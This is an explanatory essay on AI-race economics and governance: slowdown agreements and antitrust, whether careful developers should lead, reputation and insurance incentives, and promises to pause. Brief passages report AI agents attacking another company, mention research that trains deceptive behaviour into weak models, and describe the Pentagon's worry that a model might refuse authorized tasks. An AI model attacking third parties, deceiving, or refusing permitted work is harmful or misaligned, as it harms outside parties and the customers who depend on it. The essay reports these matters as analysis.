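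Verification is harder still between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts a speed limit on AI with Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

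China may also have little reason to join a slowdown. Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to stay ahead of China, partly through chip restrictions. The New Indian Express cites a preprint that models a two-player race, in which the laggard sprints to catch up when the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. The first official reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

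### Whether rivals may legally agree

Even within one country, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to pace AI development could be treated under the Act as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

Safety isn't a straightforward antitrust defense for an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Developers would come close to making the same argument if they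 said they had to slow down together because rivalry makes them careless. A common testing standard would be easier to defend than a cap on capability, since it would leave developers free to compete on everything else.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research and standard-setting, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial. The firm therefore stresses the importance of involving the government and possibly creating a new legal exemption. It also notes that companies would face risks outside competition law, including from their directors' duties to shareholders. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A US exemption would not protect developers from competition authorities in other countries.

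Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a way around part of the problem. Its firms sign no agreement, and each slows down for its own reasons after watching the other's progress. US law generally allows competitors to respond independently to what they see each other do, although exchanging confidential plans could count as evidence of a secret agreement. Developers that published independent measurements of their internal models might therefore be able to adjust their speed in response to each other with less legal risk than if they negotiated a limit.

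### Who profits from a slower race

Agreements between competitors to slow down draw suspicion under competition law because companies can profit from them at their customers' expense. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this objection to pacing. It argues that established developers could afford the new requirements while start-ups couldn't, and that pacing would also hurt open models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

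In Fudenberg and Koh's model, equal progress raises both firms' profits, so without any danger they would lose money by slowing down. This result assumes that development costs nothing and that α is greater than β. If β were 45 instead of 35 in the example in years, a joint race would shrink each firm's profits by 5% a year, and both would want to slow down even if AI were harmless. High development costs would have a similar effect. Real developers spend enormous sums on research, so their wish to slow down together doesn't prove that they fear a catastrophe.

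A selfish motive doesn't make the danger less real. Whether an agreement protects incumbents depends a good deal on what it limits. If it capped the most capable systems, smaller developers would catch up and the leader would lose its advantage, as in the pacing equilibrium. An equal limit on every company's rate of progress would keep the leader in front and make its customers wait longer for better products.

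## Can a safety-minded developer lower risk by leading the market?

Developers haven't agreed to limit how fast they develop AI. A company that expects they never will may conclude that the best remaining hope is for the most careful firm to win. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave similar reasons for building frontier models. The argument is about everyone's safety, so a firm's profits don't show whether it is right.

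### The argument in the developers' own words

The argument has six premises:

1. Powerful AI will come whatever this firm does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to "authoritarian powers".
2. Safety research needs the strongest models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence.
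3. Other firms copy a careful leader. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and in his second essay he writes that a leader can pull others up "with more force".
4. A firm at the frontier has a voice in policy. In its Charter, OpenAI said that it had to lead in capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic makes policy one of four priorities in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.
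5. A leader can spend part of its lead on caution, as Amodei says Anthropic has often done.
6. Revenue pays for the research and keeps the firm at the front.

The Charter applied the argument to any careful developer. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI has since put less weight on a single careful winner and now describes the safer future as one where "power is broadly distributed". In a later statement of principles, it also defends releasing each new level of capability so that society can adapt in steps. This safety argument for early release doesn't require the firm to win.

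Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's pacing proposal. But someone can want a slower race without believing that a careful firm should lead it.

### When entry lowers the risk

Suppose that every firm now in the race would run a 20% risk of catastrophe if it were first to build a very powerful system. A more careful firm, which would run a 15% risk, is deciding whether to enter. It would have a 30% chance of being first. All these numbers are invented. If it enters, the total risk is

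0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%,

which is 1.5 percentage points lower than before. But a new competitor may also hurry everyone. If the faster race adds more than 1.5 points to every firm's risk, the careful firm does harm by entering, even though it is safer than all its rivals.

Copied norms raise this limit. Suppose that the firm's example leads its rivals to adopt practices that cut their own risk by 2 points. In the 70% of cases where a rival comes first, the risk is then 2 points lower, which is worth 1.4 points on average. Entry now helps as long as the faster race adds less than 2.9 points. The general condition is

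*pd* + (1 − *p*)*n* > *h*,

where *p* is the firm's chance of being first, *d* is how far its risk lies below its rivals' original risk, *n* is the cut in the rivals' risk through copying, and *h* is what the faster race adds to everyone's risk. The table gives the left side in percentage points.

| Chance of being first | Nobody copies | Rivals cut their risk by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.3 |
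| 30% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A firm has a weaker safety reason to lead if rivals copy its safety practices, because a rival's victory is then less dangerous. Raising the firm's chance of being first from 10% to 50% lowers risk by 2 points if nobody copies it, but by only 1.2 points if rivals do. This doesn't apply if rivals copy the firm because it leads.

### Who would lead instead?

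Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said that people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel compelled to race because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

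"Powerful AI will come anyway" can mean that it will come eventually, or that it would come just as soon if one developer quit. The first claim is hard to dispute while several large companies are trying to build powerful AI. The second is doubtful if, as Alberto judges, two American companies dominate the frontier, because if one of them left, the other would have no close rival for a time and might slow down.

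The calculation also assumes that the new firm takes its chance of winning from less careful firms. If half of that chance instead comes from another developer with a 15% risk, the new firm's entry lowers total risk by only 0.75 percentage points.

Anthropic's founders might also have made OpenAI safer if they had stayed there. Suppose their presence would have kept the rivals' risk at 19% instead of 20%. Their departure to start a new firm then lowers total risk from 19% to 18.5%, which is only a third of the apparent reduction from 20%. Coxon's impression that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic have, fits the idea that safety-minded people left one for the other. But it is one man's impression, and the difference could have other causes.

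### Hurrying the rivals

In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto says that OpenAI was founded to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. He is simplifying the founders' motives, and investors would probably have funded some new competitors anyway. Still, if people start companies because they distrust the leader, each supposedly careful entrant can give the next founder a reason to enter.

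Some of the acceleration came before Anthropic existed. *Core views* says that several of Anthropic's founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that larger models trained on more data improve predictably. The same team led the training of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Both gave other companies a reason to spend more on computing power.

Release dates also offer some evidence. OpenAI, which was founded to make AI safe, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Google already had the underlying technology, so ChatGPT more clearly hastened the release of products than the research behind them. But products bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more research.

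Anthropic tries to limit how much it speeds up the field by not publishing most of its capability research. But it can't hide how good its products are, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, induces others to race too. Nobody has measured how much risk this adds. In the example, entry would still be worthwhile if it added 1 point, even if nobody copied the firm, but would be harmful if it added 3 points, even if others did.

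### Research on the strongest models

*Core views* gives several reasons why safety research needs large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other so that a person can judge the answer, work only with capable models. Researchers also need to see how methods change with scale. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the proof will have to come from them. Renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and training experiments require the model itself.

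This argument supports being near the front more than being first, because a developer a few months behind the leader could probably do most of the same research. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, calls staying "close to the frontier" perhaps the company's top priority in the current period, subject to safety constraints.

Some safety research doesn't require access to the strongest models. *Core views* reports progress in interpreting small language models and proposes studying deceptive behavior by training it into models too weak to be dangerous. Outsiders can also experiment on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, although the strongest models are usually closed.

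Amodei's later comments support the premise for today's models but weaken it for earlier ones. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because studying alignment in the models of the time was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls current models, by contrast, an "almost endless gold mine of insight". By his account, Anthropic could learn little about aligning dangerous systems from its early models. Its best defense is that it had to compete in 2023 to have access to frontier models in 2026.

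That access hasn't yet led to a solution to the main problem. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon by saying that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The problem may just be hard, and frontier research may have made it easier. But a firm that justifies racing by its research needs results before the dangerous systems arrive.

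### What other firms copied

Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, complained in his notes on *Core views* that it doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's second essay offers recruiting as a mechanism. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He gives no names or dates. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in.

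Published safety policies provide a clearer test. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. The sequence suggests that the later two developers copied Anthropic, but governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

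The dates are decent evidence that careful firms can set norms. They are also evidence that a firm can do so without leading the market, since OpenAI, not Anthropic, led it at the time. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the race to the top also works when the careful firm is behind, though less powerfully.

The clearest case of copying is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. But a copied promise lowers risk only if companies keep it. Mowshowitz finds that neither company gives evaluators everything the promise implied, partly to protect its intellectual property.

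Weak norms can spread the same way. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that Anthropic was the first developer to write a second, weaker safety framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. If rivals follow that example, *n* in the formula could be negative.

### Spending a lead

Anthropic has held back models at least twice when doing so could hurt its business. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core views* says the company began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. By then, ChatGPT had taken the position that Claude might have had. The public gained a delay of a few months at most, because Anthropic could delay the release of such a model only until a rival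 released something similar.

In the second case, Anthropic made better use of the time. By April 2026, its model Claude Mythos had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #163*. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave cybersecurity companies access so that they could fix the flaws first. This is the strongest support for the fifth premise, because only the first developer to reach such a capability can give defenders a head start. Anthropic also had the money to wait. Its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion since the start of the year, although that doesn't show how much more it would have earned by releasing Mythos.

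In both cases, Anthropic delayed a public release while it kept developing its models. A delay can prevent misuse, but it does much less to reduce the risk that a company loses control of a system it uses internally.

Calvin also quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can slow down for safety only as much as its lead allows. This resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader that is barely ahead can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead. The firm's 15% risk in the entry calculation may therefore apply only when it is comfortably ahead. If it would cut corners like everyone else in a third of its victories, its entry lowers total risk by 1 percentage point instead of 1.5.

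### Influence on governments

Policymakers do listen to leading developers. Amodei notes that the White House Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already promised. He also counts Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, among the choices that had downsides for the company. But this influence has limits, as President Trump showed when he rejected a slowdown.

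A firm can also use its influence for its own benefit. Calvin objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress because he thinks it would override much of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei has since written that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

### Can a firm judge its own caution?

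Every developer that uses this argument must believe it is safer than its rivals, and they can't all be right. Suppose the risk is 20% and three firms enter one after another. Each expects to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points through its own care and raise it by 1 point by speeding up the race, for a net reduction of half a point. If all three are no safer than the existing firm, they raise the risk to 23%.

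OpenAI tried to address this problem by promising to stop competing with a more careful rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. It suggested that the promise would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would itself decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and it still competes with Anthropic.

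The best reply is that the firms differ and that outsiders can check this. Amodei lists several choices that he says cost Anthropic money, including very strict filters against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a dispute with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of the choices. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if they had full access and could publish what they found.

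Even a firm that starts out careful may change under commercial pressure. According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2016 mission statement promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2017, Altman said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the company's restructuring, quotes this statement and argues that safeguards Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. Similarly, Matuschak argues that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to accelerate.

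The sixth premise adds to this pressure. Revenue pays for safety research, but it also pays for computing power, and Calvin lists $500 billion in computing deals among Anthropic's commitments. A company with bills of that size has to keep its sales growing. If pressure shrinks the gap between the careful firm and its rivals from 5 points to 2 by the time the dangerous system arrives, the benefit of entry falls from 1.5 points to 0.6, while any harm from a faster race remains.

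A developer that profits from building AI also decides when the danger is too great to continue. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be built safely, or why the company would notice if it couldn't. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, and that has not led Anthropic to stop. The news site Quartz interpreted Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as partly "a positioning statement" for his company.

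Anthropic's defenders can point to Hubinger's frankness, since a company that cared only about its image would hardly want its head of alignment science to say such things in public. But Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Liron Shapira.

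### Leaving is a different decision

Someone who thinks Anthropic should never have entered the race can still think it should stay. Suppose the careful firm's entry added 2 points to everyone's risk, so that it now runs a 17% risk and its rivals run 22%. The overall risk is 20.5%, compared with 20% if it had stayed out, so its entry was a mistake. But rivals that have already bought chips and hired researchers won't slow all the way down if it leaves. If its departure removes only half of the added risk, its rivals run a 21% risk, so leaving raises the overall risk again.

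The blogger Scott Alexander defends careful developers on similar grounds. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* describes his argument against SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander wants a global pause but expects the attempt to fail. If it does, he argues, survival depends on companies that take alignment seriously, and a campaign to make those companies and their employees quit leaves AI development to others. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks that public resignations work, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

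Much of the dispute between Alexander and Mowshowitz depends on how much the firm's departure would raise the chance of a global pause. In the example, suppose that a pause would cut the risk to 5% and has no chance of happening if the firm stays. The firm should then leave if doing so raises the chance of a pause by more than about 3 percentage points. Alexander's position makes sense if the real effect is smaller, and Mowshowitz's if it is larger.

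No leading developer has left the race, but Coxon's resignation shows how much attention one employee can attract. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. A whole company's departure would presumably attract more attention, but a promised bill in one country is far from a global pause.

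## Do customers and insurers pay for safety?

A careful developer would be under less pressure to drop its precautions if they paid for themselves, and some clearly can. A model that fails less often costs its maker less in refunds, repairs and lawsuits, and can attract buyers who would reject a less reliable one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that unreliability has slowed the use of language models in core financial work, so the first developer to solve hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact, would gain a large advantage. Safety may also help with hiring, since Amodei says some recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices. An insurer that can see a developer's precautions may charge that developer less.

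The commercial value of trust is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. They also report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so the failures so far have evidently not deterred many people.

### The price of a good reputation

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when a firm that cares only about money will keep a promise of quality that no court enforces. In the model, buyers discover a product's quality only after they buy it. If a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers hear about it and stop buying from it.

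Suppose that the firm earns a margin of *m* in each period, over and above the costs it could avoid by closing down. If it skimps on quality, it saves *s*. At a discount rate of *r*, an endless series of future margins is worth *m*/*r* today, and the firm loses all of it if its buyers leave. It therefore keeps quality up if *s* is less than *m*/*r*, which means

*m* > *rs*.

With a saving of 5 and a discount rate of 10%, a margin of 0.5 per period is enough. (Klein and Leffler also let a cheating firm expand its output, which raises the required margin somewhat.)

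Perfect competition pushes the price down to cost, so a firm loses nothing when its buyers leave. Buyers therefore expect it to cheat and refuse to pay for high quality, so no firm supplies it. Even perfect communication among buyers doesn't solve this. To get high quality, buyers have to pay more than the product costs to make, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

This is a real commercial argument for market power, because a firm that can charge more has more to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research with a similar result, that reputation becomes less effective at keeping products safe as competition increases. But a firm can have a lot to lose without being very profitable overall, because what it stands to lose is its margin over the costs it could still avoid. A developer can't recover what it has already spent on training a model,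 so most of what customers pay above the running costs counts towards that margin, even if the company as a whole is unprofitable.

Market power also weakens the incentive to maintain quality, because dissatisfied customers need another supplier to switch to. If only a share *x* of them would leave, the firm maintains quality only if its margin exceeds *rs*/*x*. Suppose *rs* is 0.5. A competitive firm with a margin of 1 that would lose all its customers maintains quality, but a dominant firm with a margin of 10 that would lose 4% of its customers skimps, because it would need a margin above 12.5.

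Klein and Leffler also note that a firm which expects its sales to grow can be trusted at a smaller margin, because it has more future business to protect. That should help AI developers. But no margin is large enough if everyone knows when the firm will make its last sale. The firm will cheat in the last period, so buyers won't pay for quality then. That leaves the firm with no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start.

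An uncertain end is less damaging than a known one. If there is a 30% chance after each period that the race is over and reputation no longer matters, the required margin in the first example still rises from 0.5 to about 2.9. A developer that expects someone to win the AI race within a few years therefore has less reason to protect its name than one that expects to sell to the same customers for decades.

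### When nobody notices

So far, buyers have always noticed when a firm skimps. If they notice with probability *d* in each period, the firm expects to lose only *d* × *m*/*r*, and the condition becomes

*m* > *rs*/*d*.

This extension of Klein and Leffler's condition gives the following margins for a saving of 5 and a discount rate of 10%.

| Chance per period that buyers notice | Margin needed per period |
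|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

At 2%, the margin has to be five times what the firm saves by skimping. Everyday faults are usually much easier to notice than this. Most customers may not even need to be attentive, because *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which extends Klein and Leffler's logic, argues that a firm may keep quality up just to retain the few customers who can judge it. Large companies that test a model before buying it could be the customers whose judgment protects everyone else.

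Rare catastrophes are at the bottom of the table. Suppose a precaution costs 5 per period and lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If buyers learn that a developer has neglected it only when the disaster happens, the developer needs a margin of 500 for the precaution to be worth its cost. If the disaster would cost outsiders 100,000, the precaution is worth 100 per period to them, twenty times its cost, but the required margin doesn't depend on this harm. However bad the disaster is, the developer can't lose more than all its future business, just as it can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

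An accident at one AI developer may also drive customers away from its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that had taken every precaution would then lose customers because of another firm's mistake, and win few of those who left the firm at fault. Its precautions would be rewarded less than if buyers could tell which firm was safer.

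Employees and outside evaluators could help, because they can see neglected precautions before anything goes wrong. In the example, a developer with a margin of 10 would keep up the precaution if neglecting it carried more than a 5% chance in each period of being exposed and losing its customers. But exposure works only if the customers care. A company that uses a model to write software bears very little of the catastrophic risk, and it may stay with a careless developer whose product is better.

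### Who pays along the supply chain

Many people use an AI model inside another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms of this kind. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If a chatbot gives bad advice or insults someone, only the firm that runs it faces a fine or a damaged reputation. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

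Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, and those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry. Suppose accidents fall in inverse proportion to safety training and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, two firms then choose 15% more training than would maximize total profits, and five choose 53% more.

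In the same example, having more competitors does not make each product safer. Each of the five firms chooses 17% less training than each of the two, because it sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents, but the industry's optimum falls by even more. That optimum is also a poor guide to how much safety society should want. Tsoy calculates a second optimum that includes what consumers gain from the products, and two firms always invest less than that, even though it leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

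The developer may invest too little in safety even by the industry's standard, because its safety training helps every firm but it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it collects half the benefit, charges a flat subscription, and must do four times as much training to be twice as useful to the firms. It then does a quarter of the training the industry would want. As long as the firms do some training themselves, they fill the gap and their products end up just as safe. But the total cost is higher, because each firm pays separately for training the developer could have done once for all of them.

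*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a legal minimum for safety can reduce safety if it applies only to the firm that adapts the model. In the paper's basic example, the developer and the adapting firm split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5.

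Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer's gain from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe.

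A stricter law that covers both companies does much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's gain rises to 0.25. Both are better off than without regulation, because each had stopped adding safety when its half of the extra revenue no longer covered its costs, and neither could trust the other to go further.

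Tsoy's model shows no such backfiring, probably because the developer negotiates its fees after its safety training. If it leaves safety work to the firms, it earns less from them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of the revenue before either invests. A real developer that sells at a posted price may be closer to Laufer and colleagues' model, at least with small customers.

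Neither model supports the idea that markets will prevent a catastrophe. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training. Laufer and colleagues represent all kinds of safety with a single number and assume that more safety brings in revenue, although precautions against a rare disaster may bring in none.

### What insurers cover

Insurers could, in principle, reward developers for preventing disasters that customers never think about, because an insurer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to charge a careful developer less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance has the greatest potential for catastrophic risks, because competition already pushes developers to prevent the frequent accidents that upset customers. Preventing rare disasters gives developers no reliable advantage over their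 rivals.

As evidence that developers neglect these disasters, the paper cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems like biased decisions. This suggests that the experts considered catastrophic risks especially neglected, but the survey measured their opinions, not what companies spend. The paper's author works for a company that insures AI and could benefit from the compulsory insurance he recommends, although he states that the company didn't fund the research.

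At the end of 2025, insurance had much the same gap as the AI market. Brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most AI failures so far, including hallucinations and copyright violations. Large customers practically required developers to hold some of these policies. Few policies mentioned AI, which left room for disputes, though courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear. Insurers had started to add AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing one for generative AI.

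A developer that made a catastrophe less likely, however, could expect little or no discount on its insurance, because the insurer wouldn't have paid for the damage anyway. Policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any single claim.

Removing the exclusions would only partly fix this. The paper estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected damage falls by $500 million a year, but a fair premium for $20 billion of cover falls by only $100 million. If the precaution costs $200 million, it is well worth taking for society but not for the developer.

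Even a perfectly priced premium wouldn't stop a race, because a developer could pay it and still gain by releasing first. Insurers have more influence when they refuse to cover firms that lack basic safeguards, since they don't care which of their customers wins the market. They can also pay for research that no single competitor would fund, as American car insurers do by jointly supporting an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. Similar ratings for AI would also strengthen reputation as an incentive for safety, by showing buyers differences between products that they couldn't otherwise see.

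The paper recommends that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' precautions. But insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Some have charged too little to win customers, and others have helped clients hide information. Pricing the insurance would also be hard, because insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to work from.

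### Separating safety from everything else

Sales figures rarely show what buyers pay for safety. By the time Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, its revenue had more than tripled in a few months. Some customers may have liked its caution, but others probably came because Claude was good at writing software. Comparing developers' safety grades with their revenue would have the same problem, because there are only a few frontier developers and they also differ in capability, price and existing customers.

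Buyers' survey answers about safety are easy to misread. A manager who wants fewer data leaks and one who fears a catastrophe could both call safety their top priority, though customers normally pay to prevent only the leaks. It would be more useful to ask buyers how much extra they would pay for a particular precaution, though people often say they would pay more than they actually do.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares at its listing even though its prospectus described existential risks. They presumably thought the expected profits were worth the risk to their own money. Their purchases don't show that they would accept lower profits to protect other people.

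Incidents are a better test because they can change a developer's reputation without changing its product. But a new release in the same month can hide their effect on sales, and many incidents don't harm customers. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's customers could have disapproved strongly and still had no commercial reason to leave. Steady sales after such an incident therefore wouldn't show that buyers are indifferent to faults in the product they use.

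### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In at least one case, a large customer penalized a developer for restricting how its model could be used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and the department began to remove Claude from its systems.

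Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two legal grounds. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

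The contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. The restriction on contractors could cost Anthropic more, since a company that does defense and civilian work may prefer to use one model for both. None of these reports includes a figure for the total loss.

Any commercial gain is even harder to measure. By refusing the department's terms, Anthropic showed that it would give up some revenue to keep its limits, which may have impressed other customers and potential recruits. The dispute broke out during the months when Anthropic's revenue more than tripled, so it didn't cripple the company. But revenue might have grown as fast or faster without the dispute.

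The case fits the theory of reputation fairly well. Anthropic's limits were meant to protect people who might be watched or attacked, but the customer was the department, and the limits made the product less useful to it. If a rival supplies the same capabilities without such limits, Anthropic loses the revenue and doesn't prevent the uses it objected to.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the department feared the company might change the model so that it refused tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. Other buyers could have a milder version of this worry, because a developer that can block dangerous uses after a sale can also block uses a customer depends on.

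## What have developers done when the two aims conflicted?

Anthropic risked losing one customer when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A developer faces a harder choice when safety requires it to stop its own work while rivals catch up. Several developers have published policies on what they would do then, and events in 2026 tested some of them.

### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

A promise to pause can be worth making but not worth keeping. Suppose that a developer promises to stop training if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, it is worth 6 to the firm at once, because it attracts recruits and reassures regulators. When the danger arrives, there is a 70% chance that rivals are far behind, and a pause then costs the firm 2. There is a 30% chance that a rival is close, and a pause then costs 12. (The numbers are invented, and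 the costs already allow for the danger to itself that the firm avoids by pausing.) The expected cost of keeping the promise is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5,

so the firm expects to gain 1 by making the promise and keeping it.

But if a rival turns out to be close, the firm has already received the 6 and can now save 12 by carrying on. It will keep its promise only if breaking it costs more than 12. People who foresee this won't believe the promise, so the firm won't get the 6. Because of this commitment problem, even a firm that cares only about profit can gain from exposing itself to a heavy penalty. The penalty makes its promise believable, and the firm never incurs it if it keeps its word.

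If the firm can lose only 5 by breaking its promise, it will pause when rivals are far behind and continue when one is close. The strongest credible promise is then one with an exception for close rivals, but a close race is also the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

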